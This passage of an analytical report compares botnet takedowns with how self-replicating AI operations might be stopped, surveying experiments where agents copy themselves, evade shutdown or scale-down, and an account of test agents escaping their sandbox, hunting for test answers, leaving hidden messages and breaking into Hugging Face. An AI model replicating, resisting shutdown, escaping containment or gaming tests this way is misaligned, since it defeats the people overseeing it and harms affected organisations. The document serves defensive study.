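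The formula for output shows why repeated takedowns could work. Suppose operators with Aisuru's rate of recovery lost their servers every 90 days and came back each time after 27 days at one third of the original level. Their output would average about 23% of normal. With a takedown every 45 days, it would average 13%. After a single takedown, it would average 31% over a year, because the 27 days offline would be a smaller share of the total. Real operators would not recover identically each time. Some would adapt and return more strongly, while others might give up.

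Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* lists the operation's early rounds. In May 2024, police dismantled several botnets, made four arrests and searched 16 premises. A year later they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued international arrest warrants against 20 people. That round partly targeted groups that had emerged to replace those hit in 2024. In November 2025 they took down 1,025 servers, and Greek police arrested the main suspect behind a program for remotely controlling victims' computers.

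StealC, a program that steals passwords and other data, is the clearest case of Endgame returning to the same target. Its developer had rented it to other criminals since January 2023 for about $300 a month. Police acted against it in June 2026 and again in November.

The official June totals combine StealC with two other kinds of malware, Amadey and SocGholish. *Operation Endgame Disrupts StealC Malware Infrastructure* (Underhill, 2026) lists 296 servers and 66 domains for StealC, but these figures probably cover Amadey as well. They add up to 362, which is exactly what remains of the official total after subtracting the 106 servers and domains that police counted for SocGholish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* gives a lower count for StealC and Amadey together, of nearly 200 servers and about 50 domains. For November, *International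 operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) gives a breakdown by type of malware.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All servers in the round | 326 | 235 |
| All domains in the round | 142 | 257 |
| StealC servers | Up to 296, probably including Amadey's | 102 |
| StealC domains | Up to 66, probably including Amadey's | None; all 257 belonged to other malware |
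| Arrests announced | None | None |
| Cryptocurrency restricted | About €41 million | None |

The seller seems to have used the months between the two rounds to start again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* that by late October the seller was back with a new product that combined password theft with hidden control of the victim's computer.

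Rebuilding also gave the police new evidence. Investigators traced the new StealC network to Virtualine, a hosting company known for ignoring complaints, which the FBI had seized in October. The head of the German federal police's cybercrime department said that anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue" (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). The second takedown came less than five months after the first, whereas police had needed nearly two years to map Emotet.

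It is unclear how long StealC's new servers ran. Martin described police taking down more than 100 in a single week. The Dutch police's announcement, *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026), says they had been watching continuously for new StealC servers since June and that 102 were now offline, 80 of them through Dutch action. That figure sounds more like a running total than one week's removals. If so, the police were removing servers as they appeared, much as Lumen did with Kimwolf, and StealC's customers had less than five months of uninterrupted use.

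### Did the first StealC takedown work?

The June takedown looks highly effective if StealC's infection rate afterward is compared with its peak. SpyCloud, a company that collects data stolen by malware to warn victims, estimated in *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t* that StealC was infecting about 9,500 computers a day at its peak in January 2026. After the takedown, the average was 162 a day.

The average had already fallen to 389 a day by the month before the takedown, so about 98% of the decline from January's peak had other causes. SpyCloud suggests two. A competitor called Vidar had released a much improved version in October 2025, and in January researchers publicised flaws in the control panel that StealC's customers used. These could expose the customers and let outsiders reach the data they had stolen. The developer fixed one of the flaws in February, but the largest drop in infections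 came at around the same time.

SpyCloud still credits the takedown with finishing off StealC, at least temporarily. New StealC infections fell to single digits a day in early July, while four competing programs stayed near or above their levels before June 24. A general slump in password theft would have reduced those too. The abruptness of StealC's last fall is stronger evidence than this comparison that police caused it, because StealC had already been shrinking for months and might have continued to do so. SpyCloud took part in Operation Endgame, so it is not neutral, but its own estimate of the benefit is small, at about 900 infections prevented by July 5.

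Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, or about 10,000 a day, while SpyCloud was seeing a few hundred new StealC victims a day. Amadey may account for much of the difference, and SpyCloud counts only infections that stole data. But if SpyCloud missed a growing share of StealC's victims during the spring, the decline before the takedown was smaller than it appears.

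### Rivals and the market

Password theft overall did not fall when StealC did. SpyCloud found that demand had moved to whichever program was available, which by the summer was mostly Vidar. Lumma, an earlier target, also revived after its domains were seized in May 2025. Its operators began restoring the network almost immediately, and Trend Micro found hundreds of new control addresses within weeks, according to SecurityWeek. By the first half of 2026, SpyCloud saw Lumma's activity growing again.

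Botnets made from household devices compete even more directly, because two of them can target the same machine. The four botnets that authorities hit in March were all trying to infect the same pool of devices, which was a good reason to act against them on the same day. But FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) describes another competitor, which Nokia researchers reported on March 18, the day before the seizures. It had infected tens of thousands of Android television boxes and was deleting rival malware from them. It was growing before the takedown, so it isn't evidence that the takedown created an opening, but its operators were well placed to use one.

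The supply of vulnerable devices also remained. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a different botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes that came with malicious software already installed. Seizing Kimwolf's servers could not affect boxes like these.

In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues examined past botnet takedowns and found that some had worked while others had no significant long-term effect. They also assessed 45 botnets active at the time and judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by removing domain names alone. This suggests that takedowns often failed because defenders missed some of the domains, and that few botnets were built to survive losing them all. The finding predates operators' use of blockchains as directories and would not apply to Kimwolf.

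*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied police seizures of websites that sell flooding attacks. The seizures came in two waves, starting in December 2022. More than half of the first-wave sites returned, with a median delay of one day, and all of the second-wave sites returned, with a median of two days. But the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Measuring only how quickly the sites returned would therefore miss much of the damage.

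The effect on the whole market was weaker. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks, and the second had little visible effect. This weakens the case for repeated takedowns, which assumes that later rounds work about as well as the first. However, Vu and colleagues found signs of a cumulative effect on people, since users felt less safe and some operators quit.

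### Software that adapts, and people who adapt it

In all of these cases, people did the adapting. When an infected television box tries Tor after the blockchain lookup fails, it is following an instruction that Kimwolf's developers wrote in advance. That instruction adds to the botnet's structural resilience, but the adaptation happened earlier, when the developers saw how they had lost their domains in December and changed the program.

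One way to tell built-in recovery from adaptation is to imagine the developers gone and the same takedown happening twice. Software with only built-in alternatives will respond the same way both times, so a defender who has found every alternative will succeed again. Sality was an extreme case, because even its operator could not safely change its protocol. Software that adapted by itself would do better the second time.

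An operation adapts more slowly when it depends on people to make the changes. Kimwolf's operators took about a week in December to move to a blockchain directory, and the group took around three months after the March seizure to add the same feature to its relay software. During such delays, the design stays roughly the same, so defenders can plan against it.

It also exposes an operation to ordinary human problems. People can be arrested, as Kimwolf's alleged operator was, although others kept working after his arrest. They can tire of the business or decide it has become too risky, like the sellers of flooding attacks who quit. They can also quarrel. After Aisuru returned, its operators sent 215 attack commands against the network of a Russian company in the same corporate group as the registrar that had suspended their domain. Bitsight notes the timing but doesn't claim to know the motive.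 If the attacks were revenge, they were a poor use of a reduced botnet and gave a company that could suspend the operators' next domain another reason to do so.

An operation can also be weakened by losing its customers. Many of StealC's customers seem to have left after learning that its control panel might expose them, and SpyCloud argues that publicising such flaws is itself a form of disruption. This works only against operations that need the trust of customers who worry about being exposed.

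A self-sustaining AI operation that could work out why it had lost its servers and rewrite its own software would depend much less on people. Police would have no developer to arrest between takedowns, and recovery might take hours instead of the week that Kimwolf's operators needed. The operation would still need a copy of its code, money for new servers and some way of finding out what had gone wrong, all of which Kimwolf's operators had kept out of reach of the seizures. Researchers have begun testing worms that use an AI model to choose their next move, but none of the recoveries described here required that kind of AI.

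## What AI systems have shown in tests of copying, persistence and adaptation

Since late 2024, researchers have run experiments in which AI agents copy themselves to other machines. Such experiments can measure copying, structural resilience or adaptation, but nearly all the success rates so far are for copying.

### Making a working copy

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested agents built on two open-weight models. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded only if the copy worked like the original, was separate from it and kept running afterwards. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 in five of ten.

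Meeting this criterion takes more than copying a file, because the agent has to start both a second model and the program that connects it to its tools. In three trials the Llama agent lacked the knowledge to do this. In one failed trial, an agent shut down its own model, treating it as a possible obstacle to the copy. The criterion also ruled out agents that depend on a company's servers, since the company could switch off the original and the copy together. But in most of the trials the copy was on the same computer as the original, so unplugging that computer would have stopped both. The researchers had also seen an agent copy itself between two networked computers in earlier runs.

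In the Fudan group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 systems ten trials each at copying themselves to a simulated target machine, and 11 of the systems succeeded. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters.

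RepliBench (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), breaks self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, including renting cloud computers, copying out a model's weights and setting up a control network across several machines. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. The model passed a task if any of its ten attempts succeeded, so a high score doesn't mean it succeeds reliably. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 52%. The models struggled most with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running.

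The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the second Fudan study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The two results conflict less than these ratings suggest, because the Fudan researchers supplied a machine that the agent could already reach, while RepliBench included obtaining one. The review also found that neither had shown sustained replication against realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

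### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, stopped giving the agent access to its target. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents had to break into a server, install a model there and get it to answer requests.

| Model running the agent | Working copies, excluding refusals | Rate excluding refusals | Rate including refusals |
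|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The rate excluding refusals measures ability better, because rewording the request often got past a refusal. Each company's models improved substantially in less than a year.

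The 81% needs a qualification because Claude and GPT agents, which have no access to their own weights, installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. If one of those copies had tried to spread further, it would have had the abilities of Qwen, which succeeded in 19% of its own runs. The Qwen agents did copy themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in a chain. From one prompt on a machine in Canada, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, at which point the researchers ended the experiment. A model that succeeds a third of the time would complete three such steps in a row only about 4% of the time, so one finished chain is weak evidence of how reliably it could spread.

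The researchers also made the targets easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and stored a password for the whole machine where the agent could find it. The prompt named the target, and every target had GPUs, the specialised processors that large models run on. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

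In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said he expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment supports his concern about copying more than his conclusion about shutdown, because nobody tried to remove the copies.

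### Surviving removal

The Fudan researchers tried shutting agents down in two studies. In the first, they added code that detected a shutdown signal and told the agent to replicate itself before it stopped. The original stopped, and a copy survived with the same code. People had chosen both the trigger and the response, so this was built-in recovery, much like the backup server that Kimwolf's developers programmed in advance. In the second study, the researchers told agents in one setting to avoid termination. In the other, they gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover that a shutdown was coming. Some runs succeeded in each setting, including cases in which an agent copied itself without being told to.

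The *SOCK* benchmark (2025) grades persistence separately from copying, but it defines persistence as whether replication continues across different computing environments. A system can meet that definition without anyone trying to remove its copies.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the test closest to a takedown. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. A setting called a deployment determined how many instances of the service the cluster should run. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available and warned that existing services might shrink to save resources. An automated process then repeatedly reduced the number of instances in the agent's deployment.

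An agent could add instances to the same deployment, but the process would soon remove them. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process wasn't reducing. Of the 21 model variants, 18 added at least one instance in some runs, but only seven ever completed the move to a separate deployment.

| Model | Runs in which it added an instance | Runs in which it moved successfully |
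|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |

These results are the most direct experimental support for the view that copy count is distinct from resilience. Mistral Small added instances every time and never escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash created more surplus instances than any other model, yet it moved successfully in only a fifth of its runs. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly raised the number of instances to nine, and the number fell again each time, though a single instance in a new deployment would have done more for the service than any number in the old one.

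The test was still much easier than surviving a takedown. The process reduced only the original deployment and did not check for new ones, whereas an engineer who noticed a second deployment could have deleted it. The models also all dated from 2024 or 2025 and were old by the time the report appeared, so their low success rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

### The AI worm and its missing single point of failure

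*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm, or self-copying program, that uses an open-weight model to plan each attack. The researchers, led from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days each time without human help. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62% of the network. Some runs reached seven generations of copies.

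The researchers gave the worm a lot of help. Their software divided the work into short stages, gave relevant advice at each one and handled the routine parts of copying. With these tools, the worm succeeded in only 44% of its attempts to break in, but it installed a copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus or other active defences.

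Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure. If defenders disable some infected machines, the remaining copies can keep running, send their requests to other GPUs and reinfect the cleaned machines. The researchers claim that disabling "any subset of compromised hosts" would not neutralise the worm, but they based this on its design and did not test it by removing machines.

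The claim is too strong as stated. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and copies on the others had to use a model running on a machine that did. If defenders disconnected every GPU the worm could use, the other copies would have no model to plan with. The worm would then resemble Mozi, which relies heavily on a few always-on devices.

The experiment also had a central dependency. In the 15 main runs, the researchers used a shared pool of GPUs for all the worm's reasoning so that they could run several networks at once. Switching off that pool would have stopped the worm's planning everywhere. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a newly infected machine in 69% of 32 attempts. This makes a distributed version plausible, but the main results come from runs in which the shared GPUs were always available.

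In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, made a similar argument about much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They wrote that small models might be months away from spreading across internet-connected household devices. They expected such a system to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, though it might take days to double in size.

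The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, the type of device that made up much of Kimwolf. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. In a separate test, agents tried to spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

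The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The devices also had an entry point that required no login, and the researchers acknowledged that this makes the result an upper bound on success with real devices. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the setup was engineered to succeed and had shown no self-replication at all. He is right that the system in this test still had a central point, because disconnecting one server would have removed the model directing it. The researchers were warning about future small models that could run on the devices themselves. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

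### Changing in response to obstacles

Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the few flaws it exploits. The AI worm chose a different approach for each machine and tried again when one failed, so repairing one flaw would not stop it. It could also exploit flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. The researchers planted such flaws on three machines and supplied published descriptions of them while the worm was running. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

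The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself, and some of these changes got around local security controls. This was the closest any of the experiments came to adaptation. But the obstacles were fixed, and nobody responded to the worm by closing the routes it used. Kimwolf's human developers changed the whole botnet in response to particular takedowns. An AI worm would match this only if one of its changes spread to other copies and made a second takedown less effective.

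In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that a copied weight file is identical to the original, so a model that spreads this way replicates without evolving. Hintze also built tiny models that reproduced by writing out a program to train their offspring, which allowed errors to arise. In the simplest version, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. Later versions improved through selection. But even for one of the smallest ready-made language models, training an offspring this way took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and it passed on only part of the parent's knowledge.

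An operation can also adapt by changing the code, instructions and notes around a fixed model, as the worm did with its code. This takes far fewer resources than evolving the model's weights, and one copy could pass the changes to others as ordinary files.

### The Safety Report's judgement and what has changed

In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also found that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

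The first of these judgements now looks doubtful. The worm ran for a week without human help, using a model published in 2025. No single agent had to follow a plan for seven days, because the software kept each decision short and another copy could try a target when one failed. But a self-sustaining operation could be built in the same way. Newer models are also much better at the individual steps. In the Palisade test, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 16% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier.

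Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Air and colleagues cite a newer estimate that it doubles roughly every four months. Over the ten months to December 2026, the slower rate would multiply task length by about 2.7 and the faster rate by about 5.7.

The finding on persistence still holds, because the later demonstrations also took place in controlled settings. The newer experiments provide little evidence on whether the difficulty with identity checks remains, because the agents either broke into machines or used ones that the researchers had provided. They never had to rent a computer as a paying customer, which is the case Qu and colleagues envisage.

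These tests do not show that AI systems tend to copy themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations.

### Prepared machines and absent defenders

The common objections to these experiments weaken different conclusions. A test that explicitly instructs an AI to copy itself is a poor guide to whether the AI would decide to do so, but a reasonable guide to what would happen if a person deliberately released it. Planted security flaws and supplied GPUs inflate estimates of how far an agent could spread. An experiment without defenders can't measure how well an agent would survive a takedown.

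| Experiment | Did agents make working copies? | Did anyone try to remove them? | Did they change in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Yes, in 5 and 9 of 10 trials | Yes, with a shutdown signal | They followed a response that people had written |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Yes, with 11 of 32 systems | Yes, with a planned shutdown | Some found ways to avoid it |
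| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Yes, with 18 of 21 model variants | Yes, with an automated process aimed at one deployment | Some moved to a new deployment |
| Air and colleagues | Yes, in up to 81% of runs | No | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes, on 62% of machines on average | No | The worm rewrote some code to get past fixed obstacles |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes, on all 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials, directed from a separate server | No | Not tested |

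None of these experiments tested an AI operation against defenders who were actively trying to take it down. Nobody studied the agents' communications, looked for every copy and removed them together, as police did with Emotet, and nobody tried again after the surviving copies had responded. The results therefore don't show whether an AI operation would be harder or easier to stop than a botnet.

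Speed is one reason to think it might be harder. In the Palisade experiment, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. But that median includes intruders who take care to stay hidden, and an AI copying itself would be conspicuous. The larger Qwen model alone required a transfer of about 119 gigabytes, followed by heavy GPU use, so Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are routine wherever people work with AI, so a copy might go unnoticed in the places best equipped to run it.

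The AI worm was slower, taking about five days to reach half of its small network. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this would give defenders more time than a conventional worm does, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models become faster. They also chose not to make the worm hide its tracks, so their experiment can't show how much of those five days would pass before defenders noticed it.

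## What an AI operation depends on and which takedown methods would reach it

A botnet operator gets most of its computers for free because the owners of the infected machines pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. A self-sustaining AI operation would have to obtain all of these itself, along with model weights, accounts and money. Each extra need is a possible chokepoint, but only if someone can cut off the supply and knows which customer to cut off.

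### Six dependencies

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. A smaller operation could do without factories and robots as long as it could buy or rent what other people made. Its day-to-day needs would look more like this:

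| What the operation needs | Nearest takedown method | Who could withdraw it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Revoking access to a company's model | The developer | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |
| Specialised processors | Ending hosting or seizing a server | Cloud companies, data-centre owners, police | The operation may rent elsewhere |
| Accounts | Suspending a domain | Cloud, email and payment companies | Weak identity checks make new accounts easy to open |
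| Money | Freezing funds | Courts, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Some funds never pass through a bank or an exchange |
| Network access | Null-routing | Internet providers and carriers | The machine keeps running and may have another route |
| Electricity | No real counterpart | The building's owner or the electricity supplier | Other customers may share the supply |

Freezing money would probably damage an AI operation more than a botnet. Qakbot's operators lost $8.6 million and carried on, partly because a botnet has few bills. An AI operation that rents its machines would lose them when the next payment failed.

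Accounts are a weaker chokepoint than they could be, because even the largest cloud companies mainly check that a new customer can pay. They ask for a card or bank account, and ask businesses for a registration or tax number too. Proposals for stronger checks would require providers to verify customers' identities, and would bar unregistered AI agents from making large payments or exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Small decentralised exchanges might ignore such a rule. The large ones are more likely to comply, and an operation could exchange large sums most easily through them.

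A cloud company that suspects a customer could start by suspending the customer's passwords or slowing down the processors, then cut the power, network or cooling at the site if the evidence became strong. Physical shutdown has an advantage over shutdown by software, which an agent skilled at hacking might be able to interfere with.

Police used a removal command against Emotet and Qakbot, but the counterpart for AI agents is only speculative. Researchers have written text that makes an AI agent abandon its instructions, so defenders could try to get a hostile agent to read such text. But finding text that works usually requires trying hundreds or thousands of versions and seeing how the model responds to each. Defenders might have only brief contact with the agent, and they would have to guess what it was going to read next. They would have a better chance if the agent ran on an open-weight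 model they could identify, since they could then practise on their own copy.

### When a company runs the model

The easiest agent to stop is one that sends every request to a company's model. If the company revokes the agent's access, it can no longer plan or act, even though its files remain on a server.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using its Claude models against about 30 organisations. It believed the operators were working for the Chinese state, and estimated that AI agents had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) credits the company's threat intelligence team with the discovery. Within about ten days, Anthropic had banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

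Anthropic needed no court order or foreign police force to ban the accounts, whereas the police spent almost two years preparing to seize Emotet. But after a ban, the people who opened the accounts could still try another company's model or run an open-weight one themselves, much as McColo's customers found other hosts.

An agent that depends on a company's model can also copy itself without copying the model. One agent may differ from another only in a handful of text files containing its instructions and memories. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, these files total about 50 kilobytes. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. To copy itself, the agent would need to put its text files on another server, download the free agent program and connect it to a model provider.

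Some AI safety researchers therefore expect instructions and memories to spread between servers like a computer virus, while the model stays where it is. Each copy could edit its own files before copying them again. Over time, the versions that survived best would become more common.

The provider could see such copies more clearly than defenders have been able to see a botnet from a sinkhole, because an agent has to send its instructions and relevant memories to the model to use it. If the provider knew of a phrase that appeared only in this agent's files, it could search for the phrase and cut off every copy at once, wherever the copies were running.

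The researchers who worry about this kind of spread doubt that the search would be so simple. Providers process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and successful agents would resemble ordinary customers. The telltale phrase could also disappear when an agent edited its files. An agent could switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model beyond the providers' reach.

In early 2026, one reason not to worry much about this last possibility was that open-weight models were poor at long tasks, so a few companies could have stopped most of the capable agents. That reason is getting weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that many models from outside OpenAI, including open ones, will soon match the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

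### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into its systems belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test. Hugging Face could remove them from its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out important security signals, detected it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13, 44% of them on Saturday, July 11. The activity ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. The company also rebuilt the affected machines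 and replaced the stolen passwords and keys.

It did all this without knowing which model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Open weights helped the defenders here, although they would make a self-sustaining operation harder to stop.

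OpenAI took much longer to act, as the dates in its technical report and its August summary show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to a hacking test and decide that they don't need to stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
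| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet |
| July 13 | Activity inside Hugging Face ends |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports the model family shut down and its weights locked away |
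| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version of the model that it had missed |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies connected it to OpenAI's agents.

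OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem and understanding how serious it was. OpenAI blocked the test 23 days after its staff had decided to let it continue. Hugging Face's defence did not stop the agents either, and between July 13 and July 19 they moved further into OpenAI's own network.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate test environments between July 7 and July 13. One company could switch off all of them, so this is another case where the number of copies is a poor measure of resilience. But OpenAI missed one version until July 29, which shows that even a model's owner can lose track of where it is running.

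The clean-up in early July is also the known case closest to AI agents adapting to a takedown. The agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and revoked their passwords, which also erased the messages. By July 8, one day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way to leave messages and a new route to the internet.

This was faster than Kimwolf's developers, who took about a week to change their design. However, OpenAI had restarted the agents itself, and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than survive. OpenAI also notes in its technical report that these agents had trained while the first message board was available, so they may have been repeating what had worked in training without understanding what the defenders had done.

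OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the next one may be harder to spot.

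### Open weights on rented machines

If an operation used an open-weight model, no developer could cut off its access to the model. Defenders would have to go to the companies that rent out the processors it runs on, which can disconnect a customer as quickly as any web host.

The hardware favours defenders when the model is large. Take a model whose weights occupy 5,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. Holding the weights in the processors' memory would therefore take

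5,000 / 640 ≈ 7.8

so at least eight servers. Few companies rent out this kind of equipment in quantity, and a customer who needs eight such servers in each location is easier to find than one who needs a cheap web server.

Infected household devices are mostly no substitute, since the model run on 15 television boxes was very slow. Kimwolf's two million devices were valuable for flooding websites with traffic, but an AI operation could run very little inference on them.

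This advantage shrinks as models that fit on a personal computer improve. An operation could also keep small models on many machines and rent larger ones for hard problems. Processors are therefore a good chokepoint for the most capable models but a poor one for models in general.

Open weights would also make rebuilding easier. Qakbot's developers could return because they still had their source code, which few others had. Anyone can download an open-weight model again, so an operation that lost every machine would need to have saved only its small files and a way to pay. Someone or something would still have to restart it. A single surviving instance with access to money could do this without waiting for a developer to write a new version or for a partner like Trickbot to help.

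The methods police use with hosting companies would still apply, but an operation could rent a machine abroad in minutes, and governments usually take far longer to answer one another's legal requests.

### Hardware that nobody is watching

The hardest case is an operation on hardware with no attentive owner, such as a neglected server in a university department or a group of processors that somebody set up in an office and left running. There is no hosting company to complain to, and the owner may not know that anything is wrong or may want the operation to continue.

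The remaining companies that could cut off the operation are its internet provider and its electricity supplier. Either could do so once defenders found the address, but neither is likely to find it unaided. A few AI servers don't use enough electricity to stand out among business customers, and traffic between two AI agents can look like any other encrypted traffic.

Governments could make this case rarer by tracking high-end processors after they leave the factory. They could require sellers to report shipments, inspect the stocks of large buyers, or ask manufacturers to build in a way to check a processor's location. These measures would work best for new equipment and would do little about the many processors already in private hands, including the gaming cards that can run smaller models.

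An unattended AI operation might persist as Conficker and Mozi have, because nobody has enough reason to look for it, but it would probably be noticed sooner if it ran on specialised processors. Those botnets run on devices that their owners barely notice, whereas specialised processors are expensive, and an owner who wants to use them is likely to discover that they are already in use.

### Acting before the operation spreads

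Some security researchers are preparing for what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, meaning AI systems that could carry out complex attacks for weeks or months without human oversight. They divide the defences into four groups. Defenders can delay the spread of the technology by protecting model weights, strengthen likely targets, detect the agents, and disrupt operations that have begun. Disruption includes cutting off the agents' access to processors and money, blocking their network traffic, and feeding them misleading text. The researchers expect no single measure to be reliable.

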